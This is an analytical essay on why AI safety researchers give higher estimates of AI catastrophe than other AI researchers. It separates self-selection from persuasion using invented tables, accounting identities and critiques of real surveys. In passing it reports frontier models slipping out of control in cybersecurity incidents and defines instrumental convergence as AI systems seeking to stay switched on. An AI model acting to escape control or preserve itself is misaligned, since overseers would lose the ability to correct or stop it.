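# Self-selection and belief change among researchers who worry about AI risk

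## The gap in pessimism and how to split it into parts

Alignment research tries to make advanced AI systems act as their developers or users intend. A machine pursues the objective its developers give it, whether or not that objective matches what they intended. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues summarize this worry, which they take from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The mismatch does little harm while systems are weak, because someone notices the bad result and changes the program. Alignment researchers worry about a system capable enough to stop anyone from changing it.

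An alignment researcher is someone whose main work is preventing that mismatch. The definition excludes the much larger number of people who build AI models, even those who worry a good deal about them, as well as people who work on AI law or policy. "AI safety" is a looser term for everyone who tries to reduce the dangers of AI, including alignment researchers.

These people worry about a catastrophe that nobody could undo. Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Human extinction would be irreversible, and so would permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer have any say over what happens to them.

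A person's risk estimate, commonly called p(doom), is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess and says science offers no way to determine the odds. It also points out that people define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. These differences matter when comparing estimates. In September 2026, a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That figure covers only extinction, so the researcher's risk estimate, which also includes disempowerment, must be at least as high.

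People also disagree about how the catastrophe would happen. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models a standard survey question about the risk and which cause was most likely: malicious use, a race between competitors, failures inside organisations, or loss of control over the AI itself. Only the last is clearly a problem for alignment researchers. Someone who thinks alignment is easy can still give a high risk estimate because they expect a ruinous war fought with AI, and someone who thinks alignment is very hard can give a low one because they trust companies to stop in time.

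People in AI safety give higher risk estimates than other AI researchers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and neighbouring fields gave a median estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. In an October 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on a similar question. The gap is 20 percentage points by the median and about 18 by the mean, but the groups overlap a great deal. Kauk reports that the middle 90% of the AI researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, so some of them gave far higher estimates than the typical safety leader.

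The exact size of this gap is unreliable. The safety leaders gave a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The AI authors gave a probability that future AI advances would cause one of these outcomes, at any date. Including any cause should raise the leaders' figure relative to the authors', and the deadline should lower it, but it is hard to say which effect is stronger. The leaders are also not a sample of alignment researchers. They head organisations or shape opinion, some of them work on other threats to humanity's survival, and they had accepted an invitation to a meeting about such threats. The two surveys were also twenty-eight months apart, which is a long time in AI.

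*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a gap that is similarly hard to explain. Its audience at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with the 2023 figure of 16.2%. The paper lists possible reasons for the difference: the audience chose to come, the population was different, the question had an extra parenthesis, respondents ticked ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had progressed for more than two years. Much of that list also applies to the safety leaders. AI Impacts, which organised the 2023 survey, says in its *FAQ* on the survey that answers are sensitive to apparently unimportant choices of framing. Grace and colleagues asked some authors about catastrophe from any AI advance, and 47% gave it at least a 10% chance. They asked others about catastrophe from human inability to control AI, and 51% did, even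 though this event is narrower and so cannot be likelier.

Still, a difference of roughly this size needs an explanation, and there are two obvious ones. People who find the high figures overblown tend to say that a field devoted to preventing a catastrophe attracts those who already expect one, much as volunteers at a flood-defence charity probably expect more floods than other people do. People who share the high figures tend to say that the arguments persuade those who study them. Even a good survey couldn't settle this dispute as it is usually framed, because asking whether researchers were selected or converted has no answer unless the question specifies a date.

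### Selected or converted, since when?

The following case is invented but ordinary. In 2019, a graduate student in machine learning would have put the chance of AI catastrophe at 3%. That year a friend gave her a book on the subject. She read it, disputed its arguments, and read the replies, and after eighteen months her estimate was 25%. In 2021 she left her old topic for a job in alignment. Her estimate is now 30%.

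A researcher might start out unworried about AI risk, become worried after reading a book about it, and then take a job in alignment. An investigator who measures from her first day at work will count her as a case of self-selection, since nearly all of her worry predates the job, while one who measures from the day she opened the book will count her as a convert. They classify her differently even though they agree on the facts. Many alignment researchers took this route, so the choice of starting date can reverse the conclusion about the whole field.

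Three dates are enough to separate the parts of the gap. First exposure is when a person first seriously meets the arguments for AI catastrophe. Seeing a film about killer robots or reading a headline does not count. A fair test is whether the person followed the reasoning well enough to say why they accepted or rejected it. Entry is when the person starts working on alignment. The third date is the present, or whenever someone asks the person about the risk. First exposure and entry may fall in the same month or a decade apart, and neither has an exact date for someone who drifts into the field through evening reading groups and part-time projects.

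These dates mark off three things that may feed the gap:

- Prior leaning is the difference in worry between future alignment researchers and others before first exposure.
- Persuasion before entry is the change of view between first exposure and entry.
- Change on the job is the change of view after entry.

Prior leaning is the hardest of these to measure. Someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe has no considered risk estimate to report, which is why the definition uses worry instead. An investigator may have to use a proxy, such as how much the person feared other technologies, or a number the person recalls years later. "Persuasion" is a slightly misleading name, because the definition also counts change from other causes. AI systems improved during the eighteen months the student spent with the book, and part of her change may have come from watching them. Change on the job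 is just as mixed, since it includes both what a researcher learns from catching a model misbehaving and what he or she absorbs from frightened colleagues.

Tracking the views of the field's members over time is not enough, since other people's views change too. We also need a comparison group of similar people who did not enter the field, whose answers show how views would have changed anyway. This group could be AI researchers who never seriously encountered the arguments, or those who did and continued their old work. The first group shows what people think without exposure to the arguments. The second group is also self-selected, because people who were not persuaded had less reason to change careers. The two comparisons can give different gaps and different histories of the gap, so anyone making a claim about the field's pessimism should specify which group they are using.

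### The identity and a worked example

Once a starting date and a comparison group are in place, the gap splits exactly into two terms:

**gap now = gap at the starting date + (change in the field's members − change in the comparison group)**

This is only an accounting identity. It follows from subtraction and holds for any date and any two groups, so no evidence could refute it.

Splitting the gap into parts is useful only if the figures for each date cover the same people. "The field's members" therefore means the people who are in the field now, traced back to the starting date, even if none of them had heard of alignment by then. Comparing the field's average in 2020 with its average in 2026 would compare different groups, since many of the people in the 2026 average were not in the field in 2020. The comparison group must also consist of the same people throughout. Its members have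 no date of entry, so each alignment researcher's dates are also used for the matching people outside the field. For example, if a researcher entered in March 2021, her views then are compared with the matching outsiders' views in the same month.

The following numbers are invented. They describe present alignment researchers and a comparison group at the same three dates.

| Average risk estimate (invented) | First exposure | Entry | Now |
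|---|---|---|---|
| Present alignment researchers | 12% | 27% | 35% |
| Comparison group | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 4 | 16 | 20 |

If we measure from entry, the gap started at 16 points. Members have since risen by 8 points and the comparison group by 4, which gives today's gap of 16 + (8 − 4) = 20 points, so 80% of it was there at the start. If we measure from first exposure instead, the gap started at 4 points. Members have since risen by 23 points and the comparison group by 7, which gives the same 4 + (23 − 7) = 20 points, but only 20% of the gap was there at the start.

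A critic of the field can thus say that four-fifths of its extra pessimism was present before people joined, while a defender can say that four-fifths of it appeared after people met the arguments. Both would be reading the table correctly. The disagreement disappears if they report all three parts of the gap: 4 points of prior leaning, 12 points that opened between first exposure and entry, and 4 that opened after entry.

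The percentages in such a split are shares of the gap, not of people. "80% was there at entry" does not mean that four in five researchers were worried when they joined, because a few very worried recruits among many calm ones could produce the same average. The shares can also fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. If the gap had shrunk from 16 points at entry to 12 now, the gap at entry would be 133% of the present one. That figure is correct but confusing, so it is safer to report the split in points.

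Means are also safer to use than medians. If a group's mean risk estimate rises by 8 points, its members' estimates have risen by 8 points on average. The median can stay the same even when nearly half the members raise their estimates sharply, as long as the middle estimate doesn't change.

How much the gap appears to grow after entry depends on the scale. Percentage points treat a move from 1% to 5% as equal to a move from 31% to 35%, though the first person now thinks the catastrophe is five times as likely and the second has barely changed their estimate. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, handle small probabilities better. In the invented table, the members' average, converted to odds, was about 1.6 times the comparison group's at first exposure, 3.0 times at entry and 3.05 times now. Both groups' odds grew by a little under half between entry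 and the present, so the 4 points that the gap seemed to gain on the job almost disappear, and both groups seem to have grown more worried in the same proportion. Neither scale is the true one, but a finding that alignment researchers "moved more" than outsiders after entry is worth rechecking in odds if they also started much higher.

### Why the second term is not yet an effect

Economists call the second term a difference-in-differences. It measures the effect of the arguments, or of the job, only if members would have changed as much as the comparison group did without that exposure or job. There is good reason to doubt this here, because people choose to enter the field partly in response to how their views are changing.

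Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 students read the arguments, all starting at 15%. Thirty rise to 25%, thirty fall to 5%, and forty stay at 15%, so the average does not change. The thirty who grew more worried then take jobs in alignment, and the other seventy become the comparison group. The thirty average 25% and the seventy about 11%. There was no gap between the two groups at first exposure, so the whole gap of about 14 points falls in the second term.

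The arguments raised some students' risk estimates and lowered others', and the field drew in those whose estimates had risen. The 14-point figure therefore doesn't show how much the arguments raise people's estimates in general. Each member can honestly report that reading changed her mind, but the field still selects people who changed their minds in one direction. A long enough series of such filters might fill a field with believers however strong or weak the arguments are. Measuring the effect on an ordinary reader requires following all 100 students, including the 70 who never entered the field.

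Measurements of how beliefs change on the job can also mislead, in the opposite direction. People probably enter the field when their worry is high even by their own standards, since a career change looks most urgent then. Some of that worry would subside in any occupation. The members' average worry could therefore fall after entry even if the work reassured no one, and this decline could hide a real increase caused by the work.

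### Leaving, not answering, and moving together

Three further processes can create a gap or hide one. The first is selective exit, in which people's risk estimates affect how likely they are to leave the field. For example, ten researchers might all enter with an estimate of 30%. Three years later, five have risen to 40% and five have fallen to 20%, so the average is still 30%. Four of the five who fell then leave for other work, and the six who remain average about 37%. A calculation limited to those six would show nearly 7 points of change on the job, even though the average across all ten did not change. If the people who left had instead been less worried from the start, the distortion would appear in the first term, because those who stayed would have a higher average estimate at entry than everyone who entered.

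Anyone who can trace the leavers can take the exits out. The calculation then starts from all who entered and has three terms:

**gap now = gap at entry for all entrants + (change in all entrants − change in the comparison group) + (present average of those who stayed − present average of all entrants)**

If the comparison group stays at 10% throughout, the invented field's gap of nearly 27 points splits into 20 points at entry, none from net changes in belief, and nearly 7 points from people leaving. Splitting the gap this way requires finding the people who left and asking them about their views.

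If the most frightened researchers leave the field, whether from despair or to campaign against AI, their departure would lower the field's average pessimism and make the gap look smaller. The Anthropic researcher's figure of more than 10% came after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, CBS News reported. But resigning from a company is not the same as leaving the field, and one case doesn't show how often this happens.

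Selective response occurs when people's risk estimates affect whether they answer a survey, and it can distort the average on either side of the gap. Suppose that half of all AI researchers put the risk at 2% and half at 20%, for a true average of 11%. If one in ten of the less worried half and one in five of the more worried half answer a survey, their answers will average 14%. The overall response rate in this example is 15%, the same rate that Grace and colleagues achieved in 2023. If alignment researchers averaged 35%, the true gap of 24 points would appear as 21. The same selective response among alignment researchers would widen the apparent gap. AI Impacts looked up demographic details of many people who had not answered its 2023 survey, to see whether those who did were representative. This check can show whether respondents resemble nonrespondents in age, country or rank, but not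 whether their risk estimates are similar.

The last of these processes is common drift, a change of view that happens both inside and outside the field, for example after a major AI incident. It is the reason for subtracting the comparison group's change. In the invented table, alignment researchers rose by 8 points after entry, while outsiders rose by 4 in the same period. A study that followed only the researchers would attribute all 8 points to the job. The same problem arises with Christiano. He had worked on alignment for years before September 2026, and Chivers presents the meaningful risk as something Christiano "now" sees, which suggests that his view changed after entry. But one man's statement cannot show whether the work or the year's news changed it.

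There are signs that people outside the field have been changing their views. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research group, surveyed national-security leaders about AI, and many volunteered that they had revised their predictions in recent months. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, says in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that several cybersecurity incidents in which frontier models slipped out of control happened after the survey closed, and that she is sure they would have influenced the results. She does not say in which direction the earlier revisions went. There is a clearer hint of a shift among AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In 2023, about 35% of respondents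 to a survey by Grace and colleagues said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, the samples probably do too, and wanting a slowdown is not a risk estimate. But if AI researchers as a group have become more worried since 2023, then comparing a 2026 figure for safety leaders with a 2023 figure for everyone else exaggerates the gap.

Drift can also mislead when the two groups move at different speeds. If the invented alignment researchers go from 35% to 40% next year while the comparison group goes from 15% to 25%, the gap narrows from 20 points to 15. Both groups have become more pessimistic, the comparison group faster, but a newspaper might report the narrower gap as a sign that the alignment researchers were becoming less pessimistic.

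A panel study, which asks the same people the same question at several dates, would solve much of this problem. If it began before first exposure, included people who never join the field, and kept surveying those who leave it, it would provide real numbers for every cell of the invented table. Dropout could still bias the results, because researchers who lose interest in AI catastrophe are also likely to lose interest in answering questionnaires about it. If they leave the study without reporting that change, the remaining participants will look more steadfast than the original group was.

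## What one-off surveys can and cannot show

Most of the figures in public argument come from surveys that ask each person once, which are cheaper than panels. Such a survey can fill in the last column of the invented table, which gives the current views of alignment researchers and others, but not the columns for first exposure and entry, because nobody questioned these people at those dates. Anyone who cites a one-off survey as evidence of self-selection or persuasion is therefore relying on a pattern in the present answers, usually that people who know more about AI risk worry more, or that worry rises or falls with years in the field.

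### Surveys of people who already worry

The 59 safety leaders who answered in February 2026 disagreed widely. Their median estimate was 25%, but individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Nine people gave 70% or more. The lowest estimate, 5%, was equal to the median among AI authors in 2023. Self-selection would produce a minimum like that, since someone who puts the risk at 1% has little reason to spend a career on it. Persuasion would too, if the arguments leave every serious reader with an estimate of at least 5%.

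The organisers warn that their respondents are self-selected, and that the sample probably leans towards people who had already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. This is a good reason not to treat 25% as the view of experts in general. The warning doesn't explain how the gap arose, because respondents could have reached that conclusion at any time before the survey, whether before first exposure or long after entering the field.

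Factors other than worry also determined who was in the sample. The organisers chose whom to invite, and the figures cover only attendees who answered and agreed to share their answers publicly. One critic objected that the guest list leaned heavily towards a cluster of like-minded organisations, which the critic guessed holds about 30% of the thinking on the subject. An organiser agreed that the list leaned that way. The leaders also interpreted the question differently from one another. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

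In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, surveyed people at such organisations and published the answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. A commenter suggested that several small effects together might explain why the estimates differed so much from earlier ones. Some of the difference could be noise. People with lower estimates might be more willing to give them publicly under their own names. Respondents also knew that the survey came from Bensinger, who agreed that his working at MIRI might have made a difference. If the commenter was right about names, newspaper lists of well-known researchers' estimates would have understated the field's pessimism, at least in 2021.

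### How much depends on the question

Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers about catastrophe in two ways. In one question, respondents assumed that machines would some day outdo humans at every task, and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They gave the extremely bad outcome 9% on average. Each respondent also answered one of three direct questions, assigned at random, about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Answers to the version with no deadline or particular cause averaged 16.2%.

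The extremely bad outcome is, if anything, the broader event, so it should have had the higher figure. Its figure was instead 7 points lower, even though both wordings went to the same population in the same month. That gap is two-fifths of the 18-point difference in means between the AI authors and the safety leaders, who answered a third wording.

This problem would mostly disappear if both groups answered the same questions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to that. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) instead of giving probabilities. For the statement "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", academics averaged 3.27, people in industry 3.57 and safety researchers 1.57, so a gap appears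 even when the wording is identical.

The safety group was tiny, though. Field's occupation percentages give whole numbers of people only if 86 respondents stated an occupation, which makes eight safety researchers. Every average in the paper for that group is a multiple of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the group came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field carried out the survey. If one of the seven had gone from strong disagreement to strong agreement with a statement, the group's average for it would have risen by 0.57.

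*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression because it let respondents answer in their own words. The team, at University College London, invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, of which 3,718 included an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team assigned each answer to up to three of about fifty categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the impact on jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control got 4.0% and existential risk 3.4%.

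O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3.4% as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in public debate. But it is compatible with the 38% to 51% of AI authors who, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Of the AI authors who rated a list of scenarios for Grace and colleagues, 86% thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The open question measures what comes to mind first, so its 3.4% is not a risk estimate and can't be compared with the safety leaders' 25%.

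O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities at all. They think it treats AI researchers as if they could see the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts replies that even rough guesses can refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. Both points seem right. A survey figure can show that many researchers see some danger, but still depend too much on the question's wording to show exactly how far apart two groups' estimates are.

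### Why a link between reading and worry cannot decide the matter

People most readily cite as evidence of persuasion the fact that well-informed researchers worry more. Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety terms, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew this term better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse link, so differences in familiarity are associated with only about 5% of the variation in answers.

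Field reports a starker contrast for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those familiar with the term, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But the familiar group was only about 25 people, of whom about four agreed. If the eight safety researchers were all in that group and all disagreed, then four of the other 17 agreed, or 24%, and the contrast shrinks from 26 points to 17. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect the difference between safety researchers and everyone else.

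The sceptics' ignorance is also easy to exaggerate. Field's abstract reports that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, and 37% knew at least a little about it.

The link is weak in the larger survey too. AI researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9% on the direct extinction questions, while those who had thought about it "little" or "very little" gave 5%. On the question with five outcomes, both groups gave the extremely bad one a median of 5%. The paper also has an unreliable table, in which 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10%. Those shares add up to about 1,000 people, which is nearly everyone in the sample who gave at least 10%, and would leave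 almost nobody among the hundreds who had thought a moderate amount.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, which implies that reading more of it would make people more worried. Grace and colleagues more cautiously point out that people may think a lot about a subject because it worries them. Refining these one-off surveys could not show which explanation is right.

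Suppose a survey of 1,000 AI researchers records who has read the arguments for AI catastrophe and who is worried, meaning they estimate the risk to be at least 10%. It finds that 200 of the 400 readers (50%) are worried, compared with 150 of the 600 non-readers (25%). This is a much stronger link than in either real survey. The following three histories would each produce exactly these numbers.

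| History (invented) | Worried before anyone read | Who reads | What reading does | Worried if all 1,000 read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried people read more | 350 | 200 of the 350 worried, 200 of the 650 unworried | Changes nobody | 350 |
| Reading makes people worried | 250 | 100 of the 250 worried, 300 of the 750 unworried | Worries 100 of the 300 unworried readers | 500 |
| Reading reassures people | 450 | 300 of the 450 worried, 100 of the 550 unworried | Reassures 100 of the 300 worried readers | 300 |

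When worried people read more, the readers are a minority who chose the book because they were already worried, and reading it doesn't change their opinion. When reading makes people worried, 40% of the worried and 40% of the unworried choose to read, so readers start out no more worried than anyone else, and the arguments then convert a third of the unworried readers. The last row is the biggest problem for inferring persuasion from a link between reading and worry, because the arguments there make readers less worried, but the readers were so worried to begin with that they are still twice as likely to be worried as everyone else.

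The final column assumes that the arguments would affect the remaining 600 people as they affected the readers. On that assumption, giving everyone the book would leave 500, 350 or 300 people worried, and the survey can't show which. It can't even show whether the book makes people more or less worried. A larger sample would only measure the same four numbers more precisely. Comparing people of the same age or employer wouldn't help either, because the histories differ in how worried people were before they read the book, which the survey didn't measure.

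Something else may also cause both reading and worry, without either influencing the other. One such cause could be the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Someone who is sure that AGI is coming has reason both to read about its dangers and to fear them, and might fear them just as much without the reading.

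### Years in the field

Experience looks like a better measure than reading, because people can't choose to have started earlier. Among the AI authors, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The share was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51.4% with ten or more and 48.0% with twenty or more. This pattern alone doesn't establish that experience of AI makes people less worried.

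The decline is small, and Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. When they measure seniority by the start of the doctorate, the decline is even smaller, from 58.8% among those who began by 2018 to 54.7% among those who began by 2003. Career changes may help explain the difference between the two measures. Someone who had worked in AI for twenty years, became worried and moved to alignment three years ago might well answer "three" when asked about time in the current field. Worried veterans would then count as newcomers, and the remaining veterans would seem less worried even if nobody's worry had faded with age.

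Comparisons of veterans and newcomers within alignment have a similar problem. Suppose that recent recruits put the risk at 25% on average and people with ten years in the field put it at 40%. Working in the field may have raised the veterans' estimates from 25%. Selective exit could also explain the gap. If half of every cohort starts at 40% and half at 10%, and all the less worried people leave within ten years, the remaining veterans will average 40% although nobody has changed their mind. Or the veterans may already have been at 40% when they joined. Alignment was then an obscure field that offered little money or prestige, so it may have attracted only very worried people, while today's well-paid jobs attract less worried ones. All three explanations produce the same averages, so the averages alone cannot show which is right.

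Repeating a one-off survey with new respondents each time helps only a little. The share of AI authors who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, so there was no sign in these results that AI progress had frightened researchers, even though ChatGPT launched between the two surveys. But the respondents were largely different people, and Grace and colleagues had widened the survey from two publication venues to six. They found that 2023 respondents from the two original venues held very similar views to the rest. Dropout is harder to rule out as an explanation for the fall. In 2022, 27% of those who started the survey didn't finish it, compared with 5% in 2023, and the 2022 figure for concern would be too high if the people who gave up were mostly unworried. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in mid-2026 it still listed the results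 as coming soon.

### Company researchers and academics

A difference between employers raises the same difficulty. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviews covered an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace until the process no longer needs people. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

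Exposure could explain this. Company researchers work with the strongest systems every day, sometimes before anyone else can, and may have seen things that would persuade an academic. Selection is equally plausible, because somebody who expects an intelligence explosion has an unusually strong reason to join the companies that might start one. People may also come to believe what makes their own work seem important, in which case their beliefs would have changed on the job, but not because they had learned something new about AI.

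The numbers are too small to help. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted, including eleven current or former company researchers and nine academics. Ten of the 25 came through other participants' recommendations or contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. Most of the others had published or presented work related to self-improving AI, so the academics among them were hardly typical of their universities.

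People who expect slower growth can also be worried. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Even if the other five were all academics, at least four of the nine academics must have named it. The divide therefore doesn't show that only people at the companies are alarmed.

### Who answers

The results of all these surveys depend on who replies. Suppose a survey invites 1,000 AI researchers, 182 of whom are worried. If a third of the worried researchers reply but only 11% of the rest do, the survey gets 60 worried responses and 90 unworried ones. Then 40% of respondents are worried, although the true share among those invited is 18%. The response rate in this example is 15%, the same as Grace and colleagues achieved, and the 40% is close to the share of their respondents who gave estimates of at least 10%.

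The general rule is simplest in odds. The odds of worry among respondents equal the true odds multiplied by how many times as often the worried answer. An observed 40% is odds of 0.67. Dividing by three gives 0.22, or 18%. The same calculation works for milder differences:

| Worried researchers answer | True share behind an observed 40% |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds as often as others | 50% |
| Equally often | 40% |
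| 1.5 times as often | 31% |
| Twice as often | 25% |
| Three times as often | 18% |

A threefold difference would need a strong cause, and worry about AI had few ways to affect who answered the 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, so most people had no obvious reason to base their decision to take part on their fears. They could still leave after seeing the questions, but only 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering any. Grace and colleagues also compared 589 nonrespondents with 369 respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women 66% as common. These were the largest differences they found, factors of about 1.6 and 1.5. It would be odd if an opinion that the invitation never mentioned had twice the effect of working in industry.

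Enthusiasts for AI safety probably answered more often, as AI Impacts concedes. But only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Even if all of them were worried, removing them would only reduce a survey result of 40% worried to 33%. Another known imbalance would lower the measured level of concern. People in Asia were less likely to respond, and respondents who took their first degree there gave a higher median probability of extinction (10%) than those who took theirs in Europe or North America (5%).

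Some people may still have declined to take part because of their views. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined its survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them said they were partly trying to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One expected it to increase support for slowing AI down, and the other expected it to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common such reasons were. But if a tenth of all nonrespondents declined for such reasons, and none of them was worried about AI risk, then a worried share of 40% among everyone else would mean about 37% overall.

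A threefold effect therefore looks implausible, but an effect of 1.5 in either direction does not, and it would put the true share anywhere from about 31% to 50%. Some well-known results are more sensitive to self-selection. The survey's headline result is that the median AI researcher gives at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. On the question with five outcomes, 57.8% of respondents did so, which is odds of 1.37. If people with estimates of 5% or more were 1.4 times as likely to answer the survey as the others, the true median would be below 5%. AI Impacts has a fair reply: the median for the direct extinction questions was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject and so had little reason to seek out a survey on it. But people who have never studied the arguments can still differ in how uneasy AI makes them, and uneasy people may be more willing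 to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future.

Self-selection is harder to rule out in the other surveys. Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues offered no payment. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey, and the 4,260 people in the analysis are only 4.3% of those invited. Their respondents may have been unusually eager to talk about AI and society, which could have raised or lowered the share who mentioned extinction.

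Selective response can also make familiarity and worry appear linked when they are not. In a hypothetical group of 400 researchers, 100 are both familiar with AI safety and worried, 100 are familiar but unworried, 100 are worried but unfamiliar, and 100 are neither. Half of the familiar researchers are worried, as are half of the unfamiliar ones. Thirty of the familiar and worried researchers answer a survey because they see it as being about their subject, while only ten from each of the other groups answer. Among the respondents, 30 of the 40 familiar researchers are worried, or 75%, compared with 10 of the 20 unfamiliar ones, or 50%. A link like the one in Field's survey could arise this way even if nobody read more because they were worried or became more worried because of what they read.

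### A checklist for reading a one-off survey

These questions matter most for surveys that are reported to the public as a single figure. The majority for a slowdown that Sandle reported would be stronger evidence of what the profession thinks if the respondents were a random sample of its members than if they came from a campaign's mailing list.

- Whom did the organisers invite, and what else did people have to do before they counted, such as attend an event or agree to publication?
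- What share of those invited is in the analysis? A response rate may count people who only opened the first page.
- Did the invitation reveal that the survey was about catastrophe, or who was behind it?
- Does the question ask for a probability, a level of agreement or a greatest worry? If it asks for a probability, check the event, the cause and the deadline.
- Did alignment researchers and the comparison group answer the same question in the same year?
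- How many alignment researchers answered? A percentage can conceal a group of eight.
- If the claim rests on a link with reading or experience, can you invent a history with the opposite cause that produces the same table? If it takes you five minutes, the survey hasn't ruled it out.
- Could people who left the field have answered?

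## Asking researchers how their views changed, and checking the answers

Investigators can ask today's alignment researchers what they thought before they heard of AI catastrophe, since most of them were not questioned at the time. This takes little effort and provides figures for first exposure to the idea and entry into the field. But the answers are memories, so they need checking against whatever the researchers wrote at the time.

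### Counting people who say they changed

The largest surveys of remembered change come from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many alignment researchers came to the field through it. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42% of 1,944 members said they now favoured a different cause than when they first got involved. Of those who had switched, 57% moved away from global poverty and 54% moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI risk, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's survival.

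About 23% of respondents had therefore moved towards the group of causes that includes AI risk. The share who moved to AI risk itself must be smaller. The survey didn't ask people which cause they had switched to, so Rethink Priorities looked at which broad cause the switchers chose when they had to pick one. Someone who dropped AI risk for pandemics would count as moving towards the long-term future. The report gives no figure for people who moved away from AI risk, so the net movement is unknown.

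Among members who picked the long-term future as their one cause, 55% had switched causes since joining, compared with 16% of those who picked global poverty. This suggests that many supporters of the causes closest to alignment favoured a different cause when they joined. But members may have first encountered the ideas before joining, and they can switch causes without changing their estimate of the risk. For example, a member who has always put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10% might switch to AI risk after learning how few people work on it.

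*Have EA priorities changed over time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) matched the answers of 184 people who took the effective altruism survey in both 2015 and 2017, so it didn't need to rely on people's memories of their earlier views. Over those two years, 36 of them raised AI to a top or near-top priority and seven lowered it from that level.

That five-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference, because only people who rated AI lower in 2015 could raise their rating. Suppose that 60 of the 184 already gave it a high rating. Then 29% of those who could move up did so, and 12% of those who could move down did, a ratio of about 2.5 to one. Hurford and Barnett also counted changes in the single highest rating. While the average was rising, 24 people moved AI into that rating, but 13 still moved it out. Some of the rise may also have been part of a wider shift in opinion, since an AI program beat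 one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

*EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports another question that bears more directly on self-selection. It asked members whether they would still have got involved if the movement had not been much engaged with the causes that interested them most. 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would have stayed away. So nearly a third believe that their existing interests drew them in. The figure covers every cause from animal welfare to AI, and people may be poor judges of what they would have done.

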